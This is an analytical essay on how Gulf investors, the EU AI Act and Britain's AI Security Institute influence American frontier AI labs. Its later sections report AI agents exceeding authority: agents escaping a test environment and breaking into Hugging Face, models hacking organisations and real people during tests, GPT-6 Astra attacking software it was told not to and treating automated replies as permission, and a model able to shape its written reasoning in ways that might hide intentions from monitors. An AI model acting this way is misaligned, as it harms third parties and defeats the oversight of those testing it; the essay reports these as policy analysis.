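Many technology companies limit small shareholders' influence by giving some shares more votes than others. Suppose a laboratory has a billion ordinary shares with one vote each and a million founders' shares with 1,000 votes each. The founders then have half the votes with only 0.1% of the shares. A state fund that buys 100 million ordinary shares owns about 10% of the company but has 5% of the votes, and it can't outvote the founders even if every other ordinary shareholder joins it.

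A fund may have more influence before it invests again. Suppose a laboratory worth $300 billion wants to raise $30 billion, and a state fund threatens to withhold its $5 billion share unless the laboratory changes a release plan. If other investors will replace the money at a 2% lower share price, the existing owners lose a little over half a billion dollars, or about 0.2% of what they own, and can probably afford to refuse. If nobody will replace it, the laboratory has $5 billion less to train its next model and will find the fund's demand much harder to refuse.

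This explains why Amodei worried about future funding rounds, but it also suggests that the threat to Anthropic is weaker now. A listed company can sell new shares to the public, which gives it more potential investors. A large shareholder could still threaten to push the price down by selling its stake, although it would lose money itself. American law also requires anyone who owns more than 5% of a listed company's voting shares to disclose the stake, which should make it easier for outsiders to see who has votes.

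Hosting data centres may give a Gulf government more lasting influence. The government can attract a cluster with land, power and capital, and the site is then subject to its police and courts. OpenAI's part in Stargate UAE is the most obvious example. An Emirati state company is building the cluster, an Emirati fund owns shares in OpenAI, and OpenAI would not have planned a cluster in Abu Dhabi without an Emirati invitation, so the UAE probably steered the choice of site.

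That choice may not matter much for what OpenAI builds. The company is also working on a similar project in Texas, and the American government supported the Abu Dhabi campus. No public evidence shows that MGX made its investment conditional on the site, or that Emirati officials have influenced what OpenAI trains or releases. The UAE could gain more influence if OpenAI came to depend on the Abu Dhabi cluster, because it could then threaten to switch the cluster off. Washington could respond to such a threat by withholding the next generation of chips.

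American investment screening limits some of these methods. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government departments led by the Treasury, can stop a foreign buyer from taking control of an American company and sometimes from buying a large minority stake. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) explains that CFIUS can also limit a foreign investor's ownership, voting rights or access to information. A 2018 law lets it review even small stakes in companies with sensitive technology if the investor gets a board seat, confidential technical information or a say in decisions about the technology. China also screens foreign purchases, and it ordered Meta's purchase of Manus to be undone.

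These rules encourage Gulf funds to buy shares without special rights, which is also what Amodei wanted. They do little about a threat to withhold the next investment, because CFIUS has no purchase to review when a fund declines to buy shares. They also do not normally cover a laboratory's choice to build abroad. The July 2026 rule also loosened screening slightly. Egan, Leiter and colleagues (2026) note in *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* that companies added to the approved list will have to make fewer mandatory filings with CFIUS when they invest in American businesses. MGX is not on the list, but BIS said it intended to look favourably on chip licence applications involving the firm.

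The Gulf governments have access to the laboratories through their funds, but beyond the Abu Dhabi site there is little public evidence that they have directed the laboratories or changed what they do. Such influence would be hard to detect. If a chief executive drops a plan because he expects an investor to dislike it, there is no written demand to find, and he may not tell anyone why.

### Foreign shareholders as a safeguard

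Bostrom thinks wide foreign ownership of AI companies would make the world safer. Under his open global investment model, one or more companies would develop AGI under government regulation and sell shares to people and governments around the world, including rivals of the host country. No country could own more than some high limit, such as 20%. Anyone might be able to buy ordinary shares, but shares with more votes could be reserved for citizens of countries that agree to rules for responsible AI.

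His argument depends on investors' self-interest. Foreign leaders and wealthy people who own part of an American laboratory have less reason to sabotage it or race recklessly against it, and they have a reason to oppose any government that tries to seize it. The plan relies on company and property law, which already exists and which investors trust more than they would trust a new international body.

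Bostrom also argues that share ownership is less unequal than control would be under nationalisation. He uses the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and close to 1 when one person has everything. Americans are about 4.2% of the world's population. If they shared control of a national project equally and everyone else had none, the coefficient would be 1 − 0.042, or about 0.96. He estimates that the coefficient for world share ownership is between 0.90 and 0.92. Both distributions are extremely unequal, and the comparison assumes that owning a share gives real influence.

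One objection to the model is that it invites foreign governments to do what CFIUS tries to prevent. Bostrom lists several ways they could influence a laboratory, including votes, lawsuits, diplomacy and, as a last resort, seizure of data centres on their territory. He also considers giving a group of countries cryptographic keys that could together shut down the company's data centres if the United States tried to confiscate it. He would accept this influence because the alternative might be control by a single government. The host country could still forbid a dangerous product, so releasing one would require the agreement of both the company and the government.

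Ownership might also do little to discourage rivals. Bostrom concedes that foreign investment is now too small to make them abandon their own projects, and that a country might continue its project even if it owned many American shares. He says only that ownership might reduce the urgency or scale of such projects. More foreign capital could also speed up the American laboratories, which would give rivals another reason to hurry.

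Other critics object to legitimising enormous fortunes for founders and early investors, whom they blame for making AI more dangerous. Bostrom's model lets governments tax the profits, but not so heavily that it amounts to confiscation. He acknowledges that people in poor countries would each have very little influence. The Gulf investments illustrate this problem, since a few rich states can buy stakes worth billions while most governments can't.

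Foreign investment in the laboratories already partly resembles Bostrom's model, but the Gulf funds seem to have much less power than he had in mind. Shares with little voting power could still give their owners a reason to protect a laboratory from seizure, but they would not give other countries much say in how it develops AGI, which was one of the benefits he hoped for. If Anthropic and OpenAI gave their foreign shareholders more say, a foreign government could steer them more easily.

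## European rules for American AI companies

While the Gulf states offer American laboratories money, land and electricity, the European Union (EU) offers them about 450 million potential customers. Companies that want to sell to those customers must follow European law, which has included the AI Act since 2024. Although the EU is not a state, this section treats it as the outside government because its executive, the European Commission, enforces the Act's rules on the most capable models.

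### What the AI Act requires

The EU AI Act covers providers anywhere in the world whose AI affects the EU market. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025), a study of how companies might avoid the Act, cites the view that this may be an attempt to stop them from choosing jurisdictions with laxer laws. The study also identifies a possible gap in which a company could process copyrighted works outside the EU and argue that European copyright law does not apply there. Companies beyond the Act's direct reach may still be affected by it through contracts. *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* (2026), which looks at organisations in four African countries, notes that European customers may demand audits or evidence of AI governance from their suppliers.

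Every provider of a general-purpose model must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Providers of the most advanced models must also address large-scale risks, including chemical and biological incidents, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

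The main way of identifying these advanced models is by training compute. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are single calculations such as a multiplication. A common approximation is:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens of training data

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just below the threshold. Doubling the parameters raises the total to 1.8 × 10²⁵, above the threshold. A provider can try to persuade the Commission that a model above the threshold poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can also classify models below it as posing systemic risk.

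A voluntary Code of Practice explains how to comply with the EU's AI Act. Thirteen independent experts drafted it with input from more than 1,000 companies, academics and other interested parties, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, though the safety and security chapter applies only to providers of models with systemic risk. Companies that sign the Code can follow it to show that they comply with the Act, and those that don't sign have to show this some other way.

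The EU's duties on general-purpose AI models began on August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. It can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as Stan (2026) explains in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine would be €600 million. In September 2026, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission could recall a model in extreme cases, according to KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026). The Commission must wait until August 2027 to enforce the rules on models that were already on the market when the duties began.

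### How European rules spread

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, coined the term "Brussels effect" for the spread of EU rules through markets. Companies adopt the rules outside Europe even though no treaty or threat of sanctions makes them do so. Bradford (2014), in *Exporting Standards*, gives five conditions for this:

1. The market is so large that few companies can afford to leave it.
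2. Regulators have the expertise and the legal powers to enforce their rules.
3. The rules are stricter than those elsewhere, so a company that follows them usually satisfies other countries too.
4. The rules apply to something that can't easily move. Consumers stay in Europe, whereas capital can leave.
5. A single product for the whole world costs less, or is easier to make, than a separate version for Europe.

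The first four conditions let the EU regulate what foreigners sell in Europe, but a European rule spreads further only if the fifth also holds. Bradford calls this spread through company behaviour the de facto Brussels effect. Companies that have already paid to comply may then lobby their own governments to impose the same rules on domestic competitors, which produces a de jure effect.

The effect of EU rules on a foreign company varies with how much it sells in Europe. Bradford says that EU rules on recycling cars and removing toxic metals from them had little effect on American carmakers, which sold almost no cars there, but did affect Japanese and Korean ones.

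Frontier AI meets some of these conditions better than others. The Commission's expertise is a weak point. Only 40 of the 140 staff in its AI Office, which oversees general-purpose models, were working on AI safety in 2026, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Whether frontier AI meets the fifth condition depends on the rule. A developer normally trains a model once and sells it everywhere, so a duty to secure its weights or document its training is hard to confine to Europe. The developer can much more easily add a label or filter for European users only, or leave a feature out of the European version.

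### An early forecast for AI

When the EU's AI Act was still a proposal, Siegmann and Anderljung predicted in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) that parts of it would spread both de facto and de jure. They thought a de facto effect was most likely for some "high-risk" products, such as medical devices and software for managing workers. Complying might require a basic design choice early in development, so a company that wanted a non-compliant version for other markets would have to maintain two versions.

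Nobody can test that part of the forecast yet, because the EU has postponed the duties on high-risk uses until December 2027 at the earliest. The original proposal didn't treat foundation models, the general-purpose systems on which companies build other products, as high-risk. Siegmann and Anderljung said that lawmakers might add rules for these models, which lawmakers later did, and that developers might make the models comply with European requirements by default.

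They also thought a "Washington effect", in which strict American rules spread abroad, was unlikely because the United States would probably not pass stricter laws than the EU. They have been right about federal law. Since 2025, however, Washington has mostly been pushing for weaker rules in Europe, which the term does not cover.

Bradford (2025) wrote that Australia, Brazil, Canada and India were working on laws to reduce the risks of AI. That is compatible with her theory of a de jure effect, but those governments could have acted for their own reasons or copied another country.

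### What companies changed

The day after the European Commission published its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025, Google, Meta and OpenAI had not decided whether to sign it, according to Agence Europe's *Following publication of code of practice on AI models, sector’s major players*. By August 1, about 26 companies had signed, including Google and OpenAI, and Meta had refused, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). In September 2026, the Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, but no major Chinese developer. xAI has signed only the safety chapter and must show in other ways that it meets the transparency and copyright rules.

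Without the EU, there would have been no Code for companies to sign, but it is harder to show that signing changed how any of them builds or releases models. Before the Code existed, Anthropic had published its first policy for managing dangerous capabilities in September 2023, followed by OpenAI that December and Google in May 2024. Leading companies also promised to publish such policies at the Seoul summit that May. The companies were already letting outsiders test their models, including the British government, which had no power to require it.

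The Code seems to be based partly on these policies. The Commission describes the Code's safety chapter as a set of "state-of-the-art practices", which suggests that the drafters wrote down what the best companies were already doing. If so, the companies influenced the rule at least as much as it influenced them, as with Dahl's head of sales, who had proposed the policies he later obeyed. The Code may still have helped keep the practices in place, because a company under commercial pressure can drop a voluntary policy more easily than one it has signed up to in front of a regulator.

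American state laws make the EU's effect even harder to isolate. Since January 2026, California has required large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents to the state. New York adopted a similar law in late 2025. The companies would therefore have to publish safety frameworks even if the EU repealed its Act. European rules may have encouraged California's, but the California legislature had already passed an AI safety bill in 2024, before the Code existed, and the governor vetoed it.

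The rules on training content and documentation probably made more difference. Developers have commercial and legal reasons not to disclose their training data, so they would be unlikely to publish summaries voluntarily. Another Californian law has required a summary of training data since January 2026, so the most distinctively European duties are now the copyright policy and some of the documentation. OpenAI now has a web form, *Submit an EU AI Act inquiry*, for requesting model documentation or complaining that the company has broken the Code's copyright chapter. This is a small change, but OpenAI would probably not have made it without the Act.

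Some companies have delayed products in Europe or kept them out. Google launched its chatbot Bard in the EU in July 2023, about four months after its American release, following questions from the Irish data protection regulator. In 2024 Meta withheld models from the EU that could process images as well as text, blaming unpredictable European regulation. Both disputes mainly concerned data protection law, not the AI Act. Google and Meta changed where they offered a model without building a different one for everyone else, and this kind of divisibility weakens the Brussels effect.

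### The Commission's questions

The European Commission first used its new investigatory powers under the EU AI Act on August 24, 2026, when it sent letters headed "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of letters. One asked developers of advanced models about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training content. The recipients were in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak, 2026), so the Commission was not singling out American companies.

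The most serious questions concern tests that summer. In July, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Anthropic's Claude models hacked three organisations during cybersecurity tests. Officials quoted in Foo (2026) said both companies told the Commission about the incidents before making them public. The Act requires providers to report serious incidents, and without it an American company would have had less reason to brief Brussels early.

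Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, still found the reports incomplete. On November 6 the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been and which had affected Europe. Virkkunen told journalists that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) adds that the Commission wanted to know how the companies had changed their safety practices in response. The replies might provide evidence of steering if they show that the companies changed something because of the Commission, rather than because of embarrassment, their customers or American investigators.

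The companies may have a legal defence, as some lawyers argue that the Act covers only models on the market, not those still in testing. A Commission official answered that the rules do not apply during tests but do apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as the official said had happened with Hugging Face. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* predicts that this broad reading will lead to a legal fight. If the Commission wins, the Act could affect how American companies run internal experiments, which would influence frontier AI much more deeply than a duty to publish documents.

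By early December 2026 the Commission had asked questions but ordered no changes. Anonymous sources told Bloomberg that it was planning to open formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI that month or in January (*Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*). A coalition of European campaigners wants the Commission to go further and build the capacity to check what companies report. They point out in an open letter, summarised in Uuk's newsletter, that the strictest duties rely on the companies' own declarations. The newsletter comes from the Future of Life Institute, which itself campaigns for stricter AI rules.

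### American pressure and the Omnibus law

American officials have tried to weaken European digital law in turn. Howard Lutnick linked tariff relief to changes in digital regulation, according to World Commerce Review's *Europe's regulatory double bind*. Around the end of 2025, the State Department imposed visa restrictions on five Europeans over the EU's rules for online platforms. CSIS's *The New Containment Doctrine* calls this an escalation. American technology companies were lobbying for lighter rules at the same time.

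The Digital Omnibus on AI, a law that amended the AI Act and took effect on July 27, 2026, did not change the timetable for general-purpose models. People who think the pressure worked often cite this law. When the Commission proposed it in November 2025, Reuters reported that the proposed delay followed objections from large technology companies. The new dates below come from The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

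| Rule | Original date | Date after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Duties on general-purpose models, including those with systemic risk | August 2, 2025 | unchanged |
| Commission's power to fine providers of these models | August 2, 2026 | unchanged |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2026, for systems already on the market |
| High-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
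| High-risk AI in products such as medical devices | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |

Providers of existing chatbots and image generators got four more months to mark their systems' output. Companies whose frontier models are used in recruitment tools also benefit indirectly from the later deadline for high-risk uses. All the safety duties on frontier models themselves remained. The European Commission also proposed in the Omnibus to give the AI Office more central control over systems built on general-purpose models, which seems an unlikely concession to American companies.

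The official reason for the postponement was that technical standards and some of the national authorities meant to enforce the rules were behind schedule. European companies and governments also had their own reasons to want lighter rules. In 2023 France, Germany and Italy opposed strict duties on foundation models, partly to protect European developers such as Mistral and Aleph Alpha. In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including ASML, Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause that would also have covered the rules for general-purpose models, which the Commission refused to postpone.

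Other Europeans wanted the Act to stay strict. *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025) urged her to keep threats to fundamental rights and democracy among the systemic risks that providers must assess.

World Commerce Review doubts that late standards were the only cause of the delay, and notes that American pressure found allies within member states and the Commission. That may well be true, but it makes it harder to judge whether the delay would have happened without American pressure. If many European governments already wanted a delay, American threats may have added little, or may have given those governments an argument they needed. David Dayen, an American journalist, claims that European resistance weakened within weeks of the travel bans, and that Brussels planned to "largely stop artificial intelligence regulation". But the Commission had proposed the Omnibus before the bans,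 and it began enforcing the rules on frontier models in August.

Most American complaints were about other laws. Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, blamed the Digital Markets Act, which restricts the largest online platforms, for "90 percent of issues" in American–European cooperation on AI. The Omnibus proposal did not change that law, and the Commission opened three market investigations under it the day before publishing the proposal, according to CEPA's *Is the Brussels Effect Fading*. The US–EU trade deal contained no commitment on digital regulation, according to a Politico report that *The Washington Effect* quotes.

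The American campaign clearly meets the criteria of direction and access. Its effect on the postponement is plausible but unproven, and the postponement had little effect on frontier AI, so the Omnibus does not count as steering. The planned proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic could provide a better test. If the Commission abandoned them after a specific American threat and without satisfactory answers from the companies, that would be fairly strong evidence that the United States had steered a European regulator on frontier AI.

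### Whether regulation can be co-optation

The best argument for the word "co-opt" starts with how companies comply. Some employees of American laboratories now assess risks, write documents and report incidents to satisfy the Commission. Signatories of the Code belong to a taskforce that the AI Office chairs. The Code is voluntary in name, but companies that refuse it face more work and less legal certainty. In a report, the US House Judiciary Committee similarly complained that European codes on hate speech and disinformation were mandatory in practice.

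People outside Europe may live under EU rules they had no part in choosing. *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power* (2025) calls this "compliance without legitimacy". *EU Digital Regulation and Guatemala* (2025) makes the charge of "regulatory imperialism" from the position of a small country whose exporters must follow EU rules or give up the European market. Bradford replies that the EU's influence abroad is mostly an accidental result of building its own single market. This is less convincing for AI than for her earlier examples, because *Brussels effect or experimentalism* records that EU governments announced when they approved the AI Act that it could "set a global standard". In 2019 Ursula von der Leyen and Angela Merkel had both called for an AI version of Europe's data protection law, which was already famous for its influence abroad.

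The argument against calling this co-option is that every government regulates what foreigners sell in its territory. A French cheesemaker, for example, must follow American hygiene rules to sell in New York. The University of Southampton's *Trump's EU foreign policy, implicated scholarship and the 'Brussels Effect'* argues that a European market rule has to cover foreign providers because otherwise they could undercut local standards. A company that then adopts the same standard worldwide does so for commercial reasons. The EU's demands are also public, European developers such as Mistral face the same ones, and any company can challenge a decision in court or leave the market.

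The second argument describes the Act better. Fining a company for breaking a published law is coercion, even when it is legitimate, and because it is done openly, Americans can object to it and elect people who will fight it. Co-optation would go further. For example, a laboratory might keep following the Commission's preferences outside Europe after the fines had ended, because its staff had come to share them. That would be hard to recognise, since many of the staff believed in safety frameworks before the Commission asked for any.

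The Act has probably influenced how these companies handle documentation and report incidents to Brussels, but there is no good public evidence yet that it has changed what an American company trained, or that it has kept a frontier model off the market worldwide.

Selznick's original sense of co-optation may fit the Code better than the modern one. The Commission needed the cooperation of companies that could have resisted its rules, and it brought them into the drafting, much as the TVA brought in the agricultural colleges. Model providers were among the 1,000 participants, and the Code resembled what the leading providers were already doing, but that may be because the experts thought those practices were good. Comparing earlier drafts with the companies' comments on them would help show how far the Commission had adopted the companies' outlook while gaining their support.

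## British government tests of American models

OpenAI, Anthropic and others have let British government scientists examine their most capable models before release, even though the British government, unlike the European Commission, can't fine an American developer. The scientists work for the AI Security Institute (AISI), a directorate of the science department. AISI says on its website that it works with developers and other governments "to affect how AI is developed". If its findings have led an American company to delay a model or change its safeguards, Britain may have steered frontier AI development through voluntary testing.

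### How AISI gets its access

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced the institute in November 2023, around the time of his AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. The institute does not approve or ban models, according to Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours*. Its researchers remove many of the restrictions in the public versions, set the models difficult tasks and give developers the results so they can strengthen their safeguards before a wider release.

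The access depends on voluntary agreements. AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model, and Parliament would have to legislate to give it that power (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). It can offer companies money and expertise. The government gave its forerunner, a taskforce on frontier AI, £100 million in 2023, and AISI is the best-funded government body of its kind, according to a Bloomberg report published in Business Standard (*Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*). By May 2024, AISI had more than 30 technical researchers and had announced an office in San Francisco.

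AISI signed an agreement with its American counterpart in April 2024 to test models together, share research and access, and exchange staff. They published joint pre-release tests of an Anthropic model that November and an OpenAI model in December. The Trump administration later renamed the American body the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), but the partnership continued. In 2026, AISI and CAISI jointly assessed Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model.

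### The test of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026. It considered the model so good at hacking that it also launched an initiative worth more than $100 million to secure critical software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* reports that some sceptics thought the company was exaggerating. Governments wanted an independent opinion, and AISI was well placed to give one. It had early access to Mythos and could compare it with its predecessors because it had been testing models' cyber skills since 2023 (Stephenson Harwood's *That Mythos moment*).

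AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. The first was a set of separate puzzles in which a model had to exploit a weakness to find hidden data. Mythos solved 73% of the expert-level ones, which no model could do before April 2025. The second was a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which AISI thinks would take a human about 20 hours. The steps depend on one another, so a model that got each step right 96% of the time would finish all 32 in only about 27% of attempts.

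Mythos finished the whole attack in three of ten attempts, and no earlier model had finished it. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. With only ten attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%, assuming the attempts were independent.

The simulated network had no active defenders, and Mythos faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but would not say whether it could attack well-defended ones. Mythos failed to complete a second simulation, of an industrial system, because it got stuck on the ordinary computers that came first. AISI later found a substantial gap between the early version it had tested and a newer one, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance*.

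### The tests of GPT-6 Astra

AISI tested whether people could supervise OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a document on the model's tests and safeguards released with it on September 3, reports the results. Without writing out its reasoning, Astra could solve half of maths problems at a difficulty that AISI rates at 30.9 minutes, up from 3.6 minutes for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. When given instructions about what its written reasoning should look like, Astra followed them 93% of the time, compared with 48% for Sol.

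A model that needs to write less down, and can control what it writes, might be able to hide its intentions. AISI did not test whether Astra evades monitoring. AISI had limited time, could not complete the tests in which the model acts over many steps, and warned that some of the maths problems might have been in Astra's training data.

AISI also ran a simulated security test to see whether Astra would attack software it had no permission to attack. Astra carried out a complete attack of this kind in 29.2% of runs, Sol in 6.3% and the older GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra still did so occasionally after AISI rewrote its instructions to make the limits explicit. It often asked for permission first, which the older models never did, but sometimes took an automated reply as approval.

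AISI had switched off the filters meant to block such activity, and Astra attacked only simulated targets. Astra may also have detected that it was in a simulation and behaved differently as a result. AISI thought the model might attempt the same thing outside a simulation.

### Whether the tests changed a decision

Neither test seems to have determined how a company released its model. Anthropic had already announced Mythos and its security initiative when AISI published its results. AISI may have shared its first findings privately with the company before the announcement, but nothing public suggests that they prompted Anthropic's caution.

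The order of events is less clear for Astra. OpenAI announced limits on the model's cyber features in early September, about four weeks before AISI's study of unauthorised attacks came out on September 28. British influence is still possible, because the testing came before the study. A Cabinet Office spokesperson told ITPro, in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, that AISI had tested Astra "only last week", before its public release. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that the system card also described outside tests, with results very similar to those AISI later published. OpenAI therefore probably knew the main findings before it released the model.

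OpenAI attributes its decisions to other causes, however. In *Path to Astra*, it says it concluded from its own investigation that the model had reached the "critical" level of cyber capability. It tightened its internal controls after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and says that using Astra internally shaped the safeguards for the public version. If AISI tested Astra only in the last days before the launch, its results probably came too late to affect much of this. OpenAI revised the system card several times in September, but did not attribute any revision to AISI in the change log.

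The finding on unauthorised attacks was also inconvenient for OpenAI, whose launch announcement said that Sol had gone beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra 0%. In AISI's simulations, which differed from OpenAI's tests, Astra did worse than Sol. Socket points out that OpenAI omitted the outside findings from the announcement. OpenAI published them in the system card, which far fewer people read, and released the model.

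There is better evidence that AISI has affected smaller decisions. In September 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI both said they had addressed weaknesses that British and American government testers had found in their safeguards. Anthropic said one of these had led it to restructure part of its defences. Cavanaugh and Camilleri, citing the science department's annual report, write that AISI has identified dozens of vulnerabilities by testing models before release. AISI's testers used to need only minutes to find a general way around a model's safety rules, but by December 2025 they needed several hours, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*. The companies also employ testers and have their own reasons to fix such flaws, so AISI can't take credit for all of the improvement.

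These repairs arguably meet the conditions for steering. AISI reports a flaw so that the company will fix it, the report reaches people who can, and the company changes a safeguard on a frontier model. The company wanted the same result, but it might not have found that flaw before release without help. The influence is small and works by persuasion. The repairs may not last long, since each new model needs new safeguards and AISI has found a way around those of every system it has tested.

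There is no public case of AISI asking an American company to delay or withhold a model. The US government, by contrast, asked OpenAI in June 2026 to limit the release of GPT-5.6. OpenAI did so, although Sam Altman told his staff that this was "not our preferred long term model" (Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026)).

AISI may be unable to tell whether a company has solved a problem. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) argues that testing achieves little if government evaluators can't verify that a model is safe to release and the company has no duty to listen to them. OpenAI had updated GPT-5.5's safeguards, and Transformer accepted that they might be robust, but its readers had to rely on OpenAI's assurance.

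By December 2026, AISI had spent five months building a simulated network with much stronger defences and had predicted that no model released that year would break into it. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The median attempt took about 15 hours and cost $168. AISI had again switched off the model's safeguards, and no human defenders were watching the network, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

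OpenAI had put the model on sale two weeks before AISI published its results. The company replied that AISI had tested an earlier version and that the released version had stricter protections, with extra security checks for customers who wanted wider access (TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*). OpenAI did not say that it had added any of those protections because of AISI's results. If it did, this would be the best example yet of a British test affecting a release.

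### Seventeen days without access

In September 2026 Anthropic did not give AISI its new model, Mythos 5.1, which was available only to certain American organisations. According to ITPro, this was the first time AISI had been left out of pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. On September 24 Politico reported that the White House's cyber office had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until American agencies had examined them. According to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*, a senior official gave the reason as "Because they're American companies" and said the administration wanted to secure American systems first.

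Washington had by then developed its own voluntary review, which could give officials access to a model for up to 30 days before release (Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026)). AISI had also had a serious accident in July, when agents it was testing acted against real people and organisations on the internet. It paused its riskiest cyber tests and resumed most of its testing only around October 1, after tightening its security (AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026)). The American official did not mention the accident, but it can't have helped the British case.

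On October 11 the Telegraph reported that Washington had reversed its decision. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the two newspaper reports. It was probably longer, since Anthropic had withheld Mythos 5.1 earlier in September. Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, had lobbied for the reversal, and he credited a summit with King Charles for bringing ministers and technology executives together (NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*). AISI was soon testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

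Britain may have influenced the White House here more than its tests have influenced any release. It wanted a specific decision about who could see frontier models, spoke to people who could make that decision, and got it. But the White House had asked for a delay, not a permanent ban, so it might have relented anyway once its own agencies had finished. The American companies may also have pressed for the change. The decision also only restored access Britain had had before. Asked whether the arrangement would last, Narayan said that a country "reliant on someone else's technology" had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*).

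The episode weakens the idea that AISI's expertise guarantees it access to American models. Anthropic had worked with AISI for years and had publicly thanked it for its handling of the July accident, but still left it out when the model was restricted to Americans. The US government had already shown with its order on Fable 5 that it could control foreigners' access by law, so a request was probably enough to get Anthropic to comply.

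### The pledge to embed evaluators

Twelve days before Politico's report, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic, in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, to letting outside evaluators work inside the company. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Such access could remove some of the limits on AISI's tests of Astra. An evaluator who sees a model during training has more time and can raise a problem before the company has set a launch date and told its customers.

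Neither promise gave the British government a right to send anyone. It isn't clear whether any evaluator has started work under the pledge, who would choose the evaluators, what they could publish, or whether they could stop a release. A company that picks and pays its own evaluators, and can dismiss them, gives up very little control. On October 12, AISI published its view of which technical practices frontier developers most urgently need and said it would work with industry to develop them. It could do that from outside the companies, but American officials who hesitated to let AISI see a finished model may be even less willing to let British civil servants watch one being trained.

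If AISI got a permanent place inside a laboratory, its influence would be harder to trace. Staff might drop a risky plan because they knew AISI would object. They might also come to share AISI's view of which risks matter. That would be close to co-optation, although the laboratory would have invited AISI in.

### Whose aims AISI serves

The British government has its own aims. Andy Burnham, the prime minister, wants Britain to be an "honest broker" that draws up a single set of global principles for frontier AI, and plans to make this work the main subject of Britain's G20 presidency (LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*). Britain has no leading AI developer, so early knowledge of American models is one of the few things that distinguish it from other governments with the same ambition.

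An American company can use AISI too. Anthropic had said publicly that Mythos was exceptionally capable, and the British government then confirmed that it was a step up from earlier models. Customers and politicians were more likely to believe this from AISI than from Anthropic. Anthropic only had to submit a model it expected to do well, and did not need to influence the result. Companies can withhold models they know will look bad, so the models in published tests may not be typical of those the companies have built.

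AISI has, however, published findings that risked annoying companies it depends on. After its accident in July, it reported that agents had taken unauthorised action in 10 of 122 runs, nearly all of it by Anthropic's Mythos 5 (Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents targeted real people and organisations during cyber tests*). Less than a month after Astra's launch, AISI's study contradicted OpenAI's claim that the model was better behaved.

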